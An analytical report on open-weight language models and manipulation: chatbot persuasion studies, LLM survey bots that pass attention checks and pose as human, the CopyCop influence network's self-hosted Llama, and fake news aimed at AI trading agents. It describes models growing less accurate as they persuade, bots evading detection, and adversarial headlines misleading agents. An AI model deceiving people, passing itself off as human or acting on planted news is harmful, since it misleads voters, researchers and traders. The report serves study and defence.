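The models in Hackenburg's experiments were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

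The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. The drop was much larger for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% with instructions to use facts and evidence.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones. A campaign could therefore mislead many voters without intending to, and it would have little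 reason to notice because its chatbot would still be persuading them.

### What is left after a month

The researchers contacted some participants again a month later. In one set of conversations, 36% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, and in another, 42% did. The researchers didn't measure how much of the effect lasted for any open-weight model.

Conversation also lost most of its advantage over plain text within a month. Immediately afterwards, talking to GPT-4o had moved people by 8.8 points and reading its 200-word message by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. Both later estimates are uncertain, so conversation may still have been somewhat better. But a campaign that needs the effect to last until election day might do almost as well with short texts, which are much easier to get in front of voters.

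### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The useful comparison for a fine-tuned open model is with the methods campaigns already use to persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

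On college fees, a conversation raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Hackenburg's results are points on a scale, so they aren't comparable with these figures.

The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because, due to a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers therefore took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

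The chatbots persuaded people more than the advertisements did, but they also took more of people's time. In the first experiment, the typical participant wrote 68 words and received 614, which takes several minutes. An advertisement takes less than a minute, and the viewer doesn't have to do anything. The advertisements may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

Chen and colleagues also found that the closed models almost never refused. The models argued the assigned side in every conversation in the first experiment and in all but one in the second, where Claude insisted on discussing both sides. Someone who wants to argue about ordinary policies like these doesn't need an open-weight model to avoid refusals. Using one would mainly hide the campaign from a closed model's developer, who could otherwise notice it and close the account.

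Persuasion methods don't always carry over from one model to another. When Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg's instruction to focus on facts and evidence, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Anyone preparing an open-weight model for a campaign would have to test it on people, since a method that worked on Llama could make another model less persuasive.

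Chatbots also appear to shift support for candidates, which people had assumed was harder to change than opinions on policy. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in Nature in December 2025, tested 12 models across three elections. According to Science News, brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even before the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. Lin and colleagues compared the chatbots with advertisements only indirectly, using advertising effects from older experiments.

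### From a conversation to an election result

The effect on a whole electorate depends on three numbers:

change in average opinion = immediate effect × share that lasts × share of voters reached

The small Llama with its borrowed reward model moved opinion by 9 points on a 100-point scale. If 40% of that effect lasts a month, as it roughly did for GPT-4o, 3.6 points remain. A campaign that reached 1% of voters would then move average opinion across the electorate by 0.036 points. A written message with a lasting effect of 3 points would move it by 0.3 points if it reached 10% of voters.

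In a country with 10 million voters, reaching 1% of them means holding 100,000 conversations. At nine minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of voters' time. The computing would be cheap, but it would be very hard to get 100,000 people to argue with a chatbot about politics for nine minutes.

Chen's figures allow a rough conversion into votes. Suppose the 10 million people are voting in a referendum, and a chatbot wins over 20% of the 100,000 people it talks to. If 40% of those are still convinced on voting day, the campaign gains 8,000 supporters. If all of them vote, and all would otherwise have voted the other way, the gap between the two sides changes by 16,000 votes, or 0.16% of the electorate. Nearly all of these assumptions are generous, and the change would still decide only a very close referendum.

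Persuading people to agree with a policy may not change their votes, because they may not turn out or may choose a party for other reasons. The experiments also gave people one argument with no rebuttal, whereas before election day voters will hear from the other side, which can use the same models.

Participants in these studies also differ from voters because they had signed up to take surveys for money. Those in Hackenburg's study could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but they continued for seven on average, so many were evidently interested. Adjusting for age, sex and education to match the British population changed the results little. But all the participants had already sat down to complete a survey, while a voter can ignore the chatbot altogether. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the study, says it is unclear whether people would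 choose to have such conversations outside an experiment. It also reports little evidence that anyone was using these systems to persuade people maliciously at scale.

### Fake answers in opinion polls

It may be easier to change a poll's results than voters' opinions. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys on its own. It gives a language model an invented person's age, education, income, state and party, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It then fills in the survey, simulating realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

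The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that surveys use to catch bots and careless people. Some survey designers try to expose AI with tasks few humans can do, such as writing FORTRAN code. The program declined 97.7% of these. When one question required humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17.

Adding one sentence to the program's instructions was enough to bias its answers. Asked which party's candidate it preferred for president in 2028, it chose the Republican 38% of the time without the added sentence, 97% when told to favour Republicans and 1% when told to favour Democrats. It still reported the same invented party membership, so a check on the balance of parties in the sample would not have revealed the bias.

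Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US campaign. The number is so small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Seventeen dishonest humans would have the same effect, but AI makes the answers cheaper to produce and harder to spot.

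The manipulator still has to get into the poll's sample. Polls that anyone can join online are the most exposed, and Westwood thinks polls that draw phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune. A false lead in a poll doesn't change votes by itself, though it could influence news coverage and donations.

Westwood ran the main tests on OpenAI's closed o4-mini, so none of this required open weights. He repeated some tests on other models, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Seven of nine other models also pretended to be human in the pi test. The program can run on a downloaded model, which would keep a developer from noticing one account answering surveys as thousands of invented people.

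Researchers dispute whether this is already happening. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a newer study, which found that chatbots are not yet doing so. Two of its authors also work for Prolific, but Natalia Pinzón, a survey fraud researcher who was not involved in the study, called it "rigorous".

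People cheat on surveys too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global business in which people share tips for getting into surveys and trade worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

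This also matters for the persuasion experiments, because Hackenburg, Chen and Dalmiere all recruited participants through Prolific. Westwood found that his program could often infer a study's hypothesis and gave answers that fitted it. In a persuasion experiment, such a program would probably answer as if the chatbot had persuaded it. The newer study suggests that there were too few bots to affect these results much, but later persuasion studies will need to check for bots.

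### Invented people in consultations and online votes

Public consultations are easy to flood because most accept comments from anyone. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than 7 million from a single college student. Simple software was enough to do this before modern language models existed.

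The fakes were often easy to recognise because they repeated the same phrases. Two years later Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed that a language model could avoid this. He fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with published weights, on old comments and submitted about 1,000 new ones to a federal consultation on Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The generated comments made up more than half of those the consultation received, and readers did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew them.

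Weiss used open weights in 2019, when he had few other good options. Today a closed model would also work, since any chatbot will write a thousand different letters about a draft rule. An agency can protect itself better by changing how it uses comments than by trying to detect AI. Letters from invented people can change the result if the agency counts comments for and against, but repeated objections add nothing if it is looking for facts and arguments it had missed. Staff would still have a thousand letters to read, and if the agency has a model summarise them, whoever sent the most may dominate the summary.

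Rigging an online vote often doesn't require a language model. If a city asks only for an email address to vote on a playground design, a short script can cast 500 votes. A model becomes useful when each voter has to write something, such as a reason for their choice, or when fake members must take part in a discussion for months before anyone trusts them. Where voters must appear on an electoral roll, good writing doesn't help because it can't add a name to the roll.

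Fake members are mostly useless in a DAO that gives one vote per token, because someone who spreads 100 tokens over 100 accounts still has only 100 votes. They become useful when a DAO tries to limit the power of large holders, for example through quadratic voting, where casting *n* votes costs *n*² tokens. A holder with 100 tokens in one account can then cast only 10 votes, but can cast 100 by splitting the tokens between 100 accounts.

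Lending votes to small holders creates a similar incentive. In Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum, every fake user who got past the sign-up checks would have gained a share of the borrowed votes. An open-weight or closed model could run a hundred such users from one machine, each with its own opinions and writing style. Checking that each user is a different person would stop this with either kind of model.

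## Have propagandists used open-weight models, and did it help them?

Researchers supplied the audience in the persuasion experiments, but a real propagandist has to find one and usually wants to stay hidden. An influence operation is a covert, coordinated campaign to shape public opinion or debate. The best-documented one that has used an open-weight model is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites also known as Storm-1516. Its operators started with commercial models and later moved to altered copies of Meta's Llama 3, so we can ask what they gained by switching.

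### Slanted news from a commercial model

In March 2024 the security company Recorded Future identified twelve fake American, British and French news sites with the same owners. The sites had already published more than 19,000 articles, and each seemed to upload a new one every hour. According to the company's report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the operators took stories from real outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and had a language model translate them and add a political slant.

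The operators apparently published the articles without reading them. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the prompt, which asked for a conservative rewrite critical of President Macron's government. The operators also left in a note that the text presented Donald Trump and Russia favorably and Democrats and NATO unfavorably. Recorded Future concluded from traces like these that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

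A commercial model's safeguards had therefore not stopped the network from producing slanted news in bulk. Rewriting an article from a conservative point of view is an ordinary request, so a provider would have to review an account's activity over weeks to see what the articles were for.

The twelve sites had close technical ties to DCWeekly, a site run by John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016. Recorded Future thinks he very likely runs the later sites too, with support from a Moscow institute, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. NewsGuard reports that Dougan denies any links to the Russian government.

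### How researchers traced the move to Llama 3

The network grew quickly in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 200 new sites by September, in addition to 94 that had targeted the German election in February, for a total of about 300. Most of the new sites posed as local French or American news outlets, and others posed as political parties or an invented fact-checking organisation.

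Evidence suggests that the operators were running their own model by then. In January 2025 Dougan told a meeting in Moscow that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. In March a login page for a program for chatting with self-hosted models appeared at a web address linked to him. In June he told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models.

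Recorded Future considers it almost certain that the network used language models to rewrite news, and very likely that it hosted them itself. It considers it only likely that the model was one of two popular "uncensored" versions of the smallest Llama 3, which third parties had altered to rarely refuse requests. An article from February 2025 included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. That is close to this Llama's cutoff of March 2023, but models often give the wrong date. Recorded Future chose the two versions because they were the most downloaded, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't show that the network used either one.

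Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) later tested the attribution in *Propaganda Forensics*, using 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Language models tend to change a text less when rewriting it if a model wrote the original, so the researchers had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how much the text changed. The results supported Llama 3 as the source but also pointed to models from the French company Mistral. The operators may have used both.

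This test can narrow down the family of models, but it can't show where a model ran. Cloud companies offer Llama 3 as a service, so the case for self-hosting still depends on Dougan's statements and the traces of his software. Icard and colleagues took their list of sites from earlier investigations by Recorded Future and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, so their study is a separate check on which family of models was used, but not on who owns the sites.

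Recorded Future cites the Washington Post and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for Dougan's model servers. If that is right, the operators of the best-known open-weight campaign had a state sponsor and would have had other options if the weights had not been free.

### What the operators gained

The clearest gain was independence from OpenAI, which doesn't allow access from Russia and closes accounts it links to influence operations. In 2024, the network had similarly used open-source software on its own server to measure its web traffic. Recorded Future suggested then that groups under sanctions would find it increasingly hard to use Western services undetected.

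Dougan also wanted a model with different politics. In January 2025 he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and said Russia needed to train its own. There is no public evidence that he got the TASS articles or that training on them worked. The slant in the French articles could have come entirely from the prompt. One article ended with the model's own checklist of ten instructions, all ticked off, which included condemning Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, speaking well of Putin and leaving out the names of other media.

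Lower cost can't have mattered much. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each rewritten article, the first 19,000 articles would take 38 million tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, the right order of magnitude for a small commercial model, that comes to $38.

In 2025 the network added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future sees this as a sign of how valuable language models are to propagandists trying to reach new audiences. But the ability to add languages is a benefit of AI in general and not of published weights, because commercial models write these languages too, and probably better than the smallest Llama 3, which Meta built mainly for English.

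The move may have made the articles worse. Removing a model's refusals can make it less reliable at following other instructions, and Recorded Future found signs that the operators struggled to get the model to produce text in the format their software needed. A supposed exclusive about a planned Russian attack ended with a leftover note from the model describing its rewrite as clear and concise.

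Icard and colleagues found leftovers of this kind on 50 of the 84 French sites. They flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total. Of these, 115 contained the model's comments on its task, 81 contained a claimed identity, such as an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 contained stray English. Some of the stray English may not have come from the model, since one example is a standard invitation to subscribe that WordPress sites often add automatically. The operators had also left prompts in their articles when they were using commercial models, so the weaker model explains only part of the problem, and the lack of checking explains the rest.

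Recorded Future lists the self-hosted models among changes that it calls "only marginal improvements" to the network's methods, and it doesn't report that they increased the network's reach. Of 35 American sites that the network registered on one day in January 2025, only six had carried one of its invented stories or been mentioned on social media by the time Recorded Future published its findings. The other 29 were reposting rewritten news and apparently had no readers.

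### Articles, attention and belief

Those 29 sites fit the network's method, which is to fill a site with rewritten news so that it looks like a working newspaper, and then use it to publish a fabricated scandal. In 2024 Recorded Future found that people made the stories that attracted engagement, while AI rewrote most of the rest. One of the stories made by people claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought King Charles's former house for £20 million. A single post about it got more than 250,000 views in a day. By 2025 many of the scandals came with deepfake videos, which a text model like Llama 3 can't produce.

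Linvill and Warren (2023) call this method narrative laundering in *Infektion's Evolution*. The propagandists first plant an invented story on a website. Friendly influencers then repeat it to communities inclined to believe it, until ordinary users spread it without knowing where it came from. A language model can help with the first step by making the website look real. Nobody has measured how much this helps, and many people who share a story never look at the rest of the site.

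Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, worked with two colleagues to compare DCWeekly articles from before and after the site started using AI. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), they report that the site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

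So AI let the site write more without making its articles less convincing. But comparing one site before and after a change can't rule out other causes, such as more money or staff. The site also adopted an OpenAI model at that point, so the result is evidence that AI raises output, but not that open-weight models raise it more than closed ones.

The Clemson team's second study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in late 2026, measured attention to 11 fabricated stories about Zelenskyy's supposed purchases, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Linvill and Warren describe the study in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They chose stories that could be tracked by a telltale word. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier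 together before the jewellery story appeared, and nobody could discuss that story without the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore measure the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the telltale word.

In the week after a story about a purchase that never happened appeared, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy discussed that story. Linvill said that any marketing company would celebrate such a share. The team also found that some people had searched Google for the stories.

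The 8% includes posts by people who mocked or corrected the story, and by the influencers whose job was to spread it. People also search for stories they doubt. The 11 stories may not be typical, because the researchers needed well-documented ones with a distinctive word, and a story that nobody noticed is unlikely to be well documented. The average for all the stories the network invents is probably lower.

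Linvill argues that propaganda can work without changing anyone's mind, because politicians who see a false story dominate the conversation may conclude that the public believes it and act accordingly. This seems plausible, and some politicians do spread such stories. For example, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, now the US vice president, repeated one. But counting posts can't show how often this happens or whether it changes policy.

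The study also wasn't designed to show what Llama 3 contributed. The stories began in 2023, before the first reports of Dougan's model servers, and they spread through influencers. The network would probably have got much of the same attention if a commercial model or a few low-paid writers had produced all of its rewritten articles.

Storm-1516 has continued to grow. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had debunked 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine by December 2025. That year, Russian influence operations, most prominently Storm-1516, overtook official state media as the largest source of such claims. These counts measure how many different false claims each source produced, not how many people believed them. In September 2026, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described new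 attempts to undermine trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves.

### Operations that used ChatGPT and Claude

Operations that used closed models give some idea of whether CopyCop's choice made a difference. Investigators often rate them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation in category 1 stays within one community on one platform. In category 4, its material has reached the established media; in category 5, a prominent person has repeated or responded to it; and in category 6, it has led to a policy response or violence. The scale measures how far a story spreads, so a story that a million people read and believed on a single platform could score lower than one that a single politician mentioned.

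The first operations that OpenAI reported had little success. None of the five it described in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said that AI helped the operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a believable way (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*).

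The two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, did much better. One was a Russian operation in Latin America, and the other was an Iranian operation that invented journalists.

| Operation | Model | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2025 | Altered Llama 3, very likely self-hosted | Rewriting news for fake websites | Usually 3 or 4, at times 5 |
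| Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 | ChatGPT | Reports to superiors | 5 |
| Iranian articles, 2025–26 | ChatGPT | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
| Iranian comments, 2025–26 | ChatGPT | Writing social media comments | 2 |

Recorded Future rated CopyCop, and OpenAI rated the others, so small differences between the rows mean little. The ratings don't suggest that a propagandist needs an open-weight model to be noticed.

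The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in category 5, but AI had little to do with it, because the email its operators claimed to have sent to Peruvian schools did not require a language model. Written in the name of the education authority in Lima, the email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

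The same operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT for some forged documents and audio scripts, and a few of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

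The Iranian case is better evidence that a model can help. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. Small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of them, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. Linvill told NPR that the model made the writing sound authentic enough for real publications, something an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

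The same people also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. The model was equally fluent in both cases, but the articles reached more people because editors agreed to publish them. A good open-weight model could probably have polished the articles just as well, but the operators would still have needed editors to publish them.

Most other recent cases were smaller. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed Russian operators who were using ChatGPT to promote a fake institute that claimed to be based in Israel and listed American experts who had never heard of it. The operation's reach was modest, at the low end of category 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In June OpenAI had banned accounts, probably from China, used to write comments and make images blaming AI data centres for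 higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* found no evidence that the campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own accounts.

Anthropic has found state propagandists among its users too. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the company's September 2026 threat report describes Iranians who used its model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles. DiResta considers it an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion. The effect of planning documents is even harder to trace than that of articles, because the public never sees the plans.

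### Why the known cases are mostly closed-model cases

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, while only one network that used an open-weight model is well documented. These counts don't show that propagandists prefer closed models by 30 to one.

OpenAI could see the Russian operators' reports to their superiors because the operators had asked ChatGPT to write them. When operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, outsiders see only the published text and can identify the model only if the operators make a mistake, talk about it or have their files leaked.

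Suppose 40 operations use closed models and another 40 use downloaded ones. If providers catch half of the first group and outsiders identify one of the second, the public record will show 20 closed-model cases and one open-weight case, although the two are equally common. The true numbers could also be lopsided in either direction, so a record compiled this way can't show which type is more common.

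The evidence also comes disproportionately from careless operators. Dougan showed his software on television, and his sites published articles that still contained the model's notes. A more careful operator could search each article for phrases such as "as requested by the user" and delete them before publication. Icard and colleagues found no leftover text of this kind on 34 of the 84 French sites, although the network was already known for it. CopyCop may therefore be a poor guide to how well open-weight models serve more careful operators.

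Providers' reports also have weaknesses. A company chooses which cases to publish, outsiders can't inspect the accounts, and the company has an interest in appearing vigilant while its product appears to do little harm. It also sees only what happens on its own service. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in category 3, mainly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

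The main leak that could fill the gap concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents that describe a system for collecting data on individuals, creating false online personas and writing messages to suit each target. The system reportedly used DeepSeek's models. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such an operation.

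If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy's system was more ambitious than CopyCop's, because it was meant to hold conversations and not just fill websites. But a company that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate what its products can do, and internal papers are poor evidence of how many people its personas reached. DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service, so a mention of DeepSeek doesn't prove that GoLaxy ran downloaded weights. The case makes it more likely that there are open-weight operations outsiders haven't identified, but it doesn't show that they work.

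### A propaganda factory on one computer

Running such personas doesn't require a company. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether four small models on ordinary hardware could keep up a political character in online arguments. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion weights, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome but hasn't released as an open-weight model.

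Olejnik wrote eight characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate. Each of four models played every character in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. In each discussion, every character replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had won the argument. The models wrote 11,520 replies in total.

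A language model then scored every reply for how well its style, tone and politics matched the character. The choice of character affected the results more than the choice of model. When the models had to answer a counterargument, they kept more closely to their assigned ideology and produced more extreme content. If a developer withdrew one small model, a propagandist could apparently switch to another without much loss.

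No person rated or posted the replies. One of the three open-weight models scored them all, including its own, and the experiments on gaming have shown that wording can easily sway models used as judges. Olejnik repeated the scoring with randomness switched off and got nearly the same numbers. This shows that the scores were consistent, but not that they accurately measured whether a reply would pass for one from a real far-right Reddit user.

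A reply can also match its persona perfectly without convincing anyone. An aggressive, condescending persona that sticks to its ideology when challenged may well put readers off. Olejnik says he did not test persuasion and relies on other studies for it, including Hackenburg's. His experiment shows that it is feasible for one person with a good computer to produce and grade thousands of political replies without any provider noticing.

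He also argues that covert operations can't safely depend on a company's service, because the company may discover or block them. The reasoning is sound, but the Russian and Iranian operators in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT anyway, through software that hid their location. Many propagandists evidently value convenience over secrecy, though some will probably switch to downloaded models as providers catch more of them.

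Olejnik suggests that platforms could look for accounts whose tone and opinions are too consistent, since real people vary more than his characters did. This check would work whatever model an operator used. An operator who knew about it could tell the model to vary its tone, but would still need accounts that the platform doesn't remove and readers who pay attention to them.

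## Can open-weight models be used to manipulate markets?

Someone who manipulates a market needs a price to move and then time to trade on it. They could mislead human traders with false news, or mislead the trading programs that now read the news too. Trading and pricing programs can also learn to stop competing with each other without anyone planning it, which costs other traders or customers money.

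Studies of these risks and warnings from central bankers report no confirmed case of market manipulation with an open-weight model. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because investigators mainly try to find out who made a suspicious trade and who spread the rumour behind it, and may never learn which model wrote the rumour.

### False news for human traders

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. It first appeared on Facebook, and then Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including those of the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, shared it, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered once people learned the picture was a hoax. Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of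 a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market.

A false report on 7 April 2025 moved prices much further, without AI. It claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in most of his tariffs, and apparently began when somebody misunderstood a television interview with Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers. An X account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, the business channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's headline. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about 30 minutes. Michigan Public (2025) cites figures showing that stocks swung by $2.4 trillion in ten of those minutes. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story.

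The tariff report was much easier to believe than the Pentagon one, which anyone in Washington could check by looking towards the building. Only the White House could say whether it was planning a tariff pause, and investors badly wanted one. Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later.

Older hoaxes also relied on a trusted source. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false sentence about explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena (2026) recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The hackers needed the account's password, so neither an open-weight nor a closed language model would have helped them. A model is more useful for writing hundreds of different posts that make a rumour look widely believed, and the developer of an open-weight model would again be unable to see this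 work.

### What a rumour could earn

Suppose someone buys $200,000 of a thinly traded share, spreads a false takeover rumour, and the price rises by 5%. They can make at most $10,000 before trading costs.

The manipulator can make that much only if they sell everything at the higher price. If people normally trade $400,000 of this share in a day, the manipulator's buying will push up the price they pay, and their selling will push down the price they receive. If each of these effects costs them 1.5%, they are left with about $4,000. A bigger position could earn more but would be harder to sell before somebody denied the rumour.

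A free model would save a market manipulator very little. At a dollar per million tokens, generating a thousand posts of 100 tokens each would cost ten cents. Getting investors to read and believe the posts is much harder. CopyCop's 29 American sites, for example, apparently went unread.

A large company's shares are easier to sell, but their price is harder to move. The fake Pentagon picture reached accounts with millions of followers, yet someone who had bet $200,000 on the S&P 500 falling and timed it perfectly would have made $600. Borrowed money or options could multiply the profit, but they would also multiply the losses if the hoax failed. The manipulator's broker would also have a record of a large bet placed just before the false news appeared.

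### Rumours about banks

False rumours can be more dangerous for a bank, because it lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The bank had suffered real losses, but people who wrongly believe a bank is failing have the same reason to withdraw.

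In February 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study of whether AI-written rumours could start a bank run. The rumours were fake news stories saying that customers' money wasn't safe, and memes that seemed to joke about it. The firms asked 500 UK residents what they would do after seeing such material. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

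The firms then projected that 1,000 advertisements carrying such rumours would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, those people would withdraw about £3.3 million. The firms also estimated that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million.

Nobody in the study moved any money. People answering a poll have just considered the rumour, whereas most people who come across an advertisement scroll past it. Respondents can also say they would move their money without having to do it. Someone with £8,267 in the bank had little reason to panic, because UK deposit insurance covered up to £85,000 at the time. If one person in 200 moved their money instead of two in five, 1,000 advertisements would shift about £41,000, too little for any bank to notice.

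The poll suggests that people find such rumours worrying, but it is weaker evidence that a few pounds' worth of advertising could bring down a bank. A hostile government might still try, since it could want the bank to fail even if it made no money from the failure. An open-weight model could write the rumours in private, but the people running the campaign would still have to get their advertisements past the platform that shows them.

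### Misleading text for trading programs

Some trading programs rate headlines as good or bad news for a share and combine the ratings with price data. Newer ones give the news to a language model that decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts and reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026.

Several simulations show that false or altered news can mislead trading systems that use news. In one, researchers changed a single day's headlines in ways a person would not notice. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the trading system's annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7. The changes fooled FinBERT, a small model for rating financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. Anyone can download FinBERT, so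 an attacker could check in advance whether an altered headline works.

In another experiment, AutoRedTrader, the attacker wrote fake news about Bitcoin and revised it after seeing how the trading agent reacted, and 26.7% of the fake items changed the agent's trade. A real trader wouldn't show an attacker these reactions, but if the trader used an open-weight model, the attacker could get similar feedback from a downloaded copy. *TradeTrap*, a December 2025 study, put coordinated fake news into the feeds that a trading agent was already reading. The agent did worse than with genuine news, and its results fell back towards the market benchmark.

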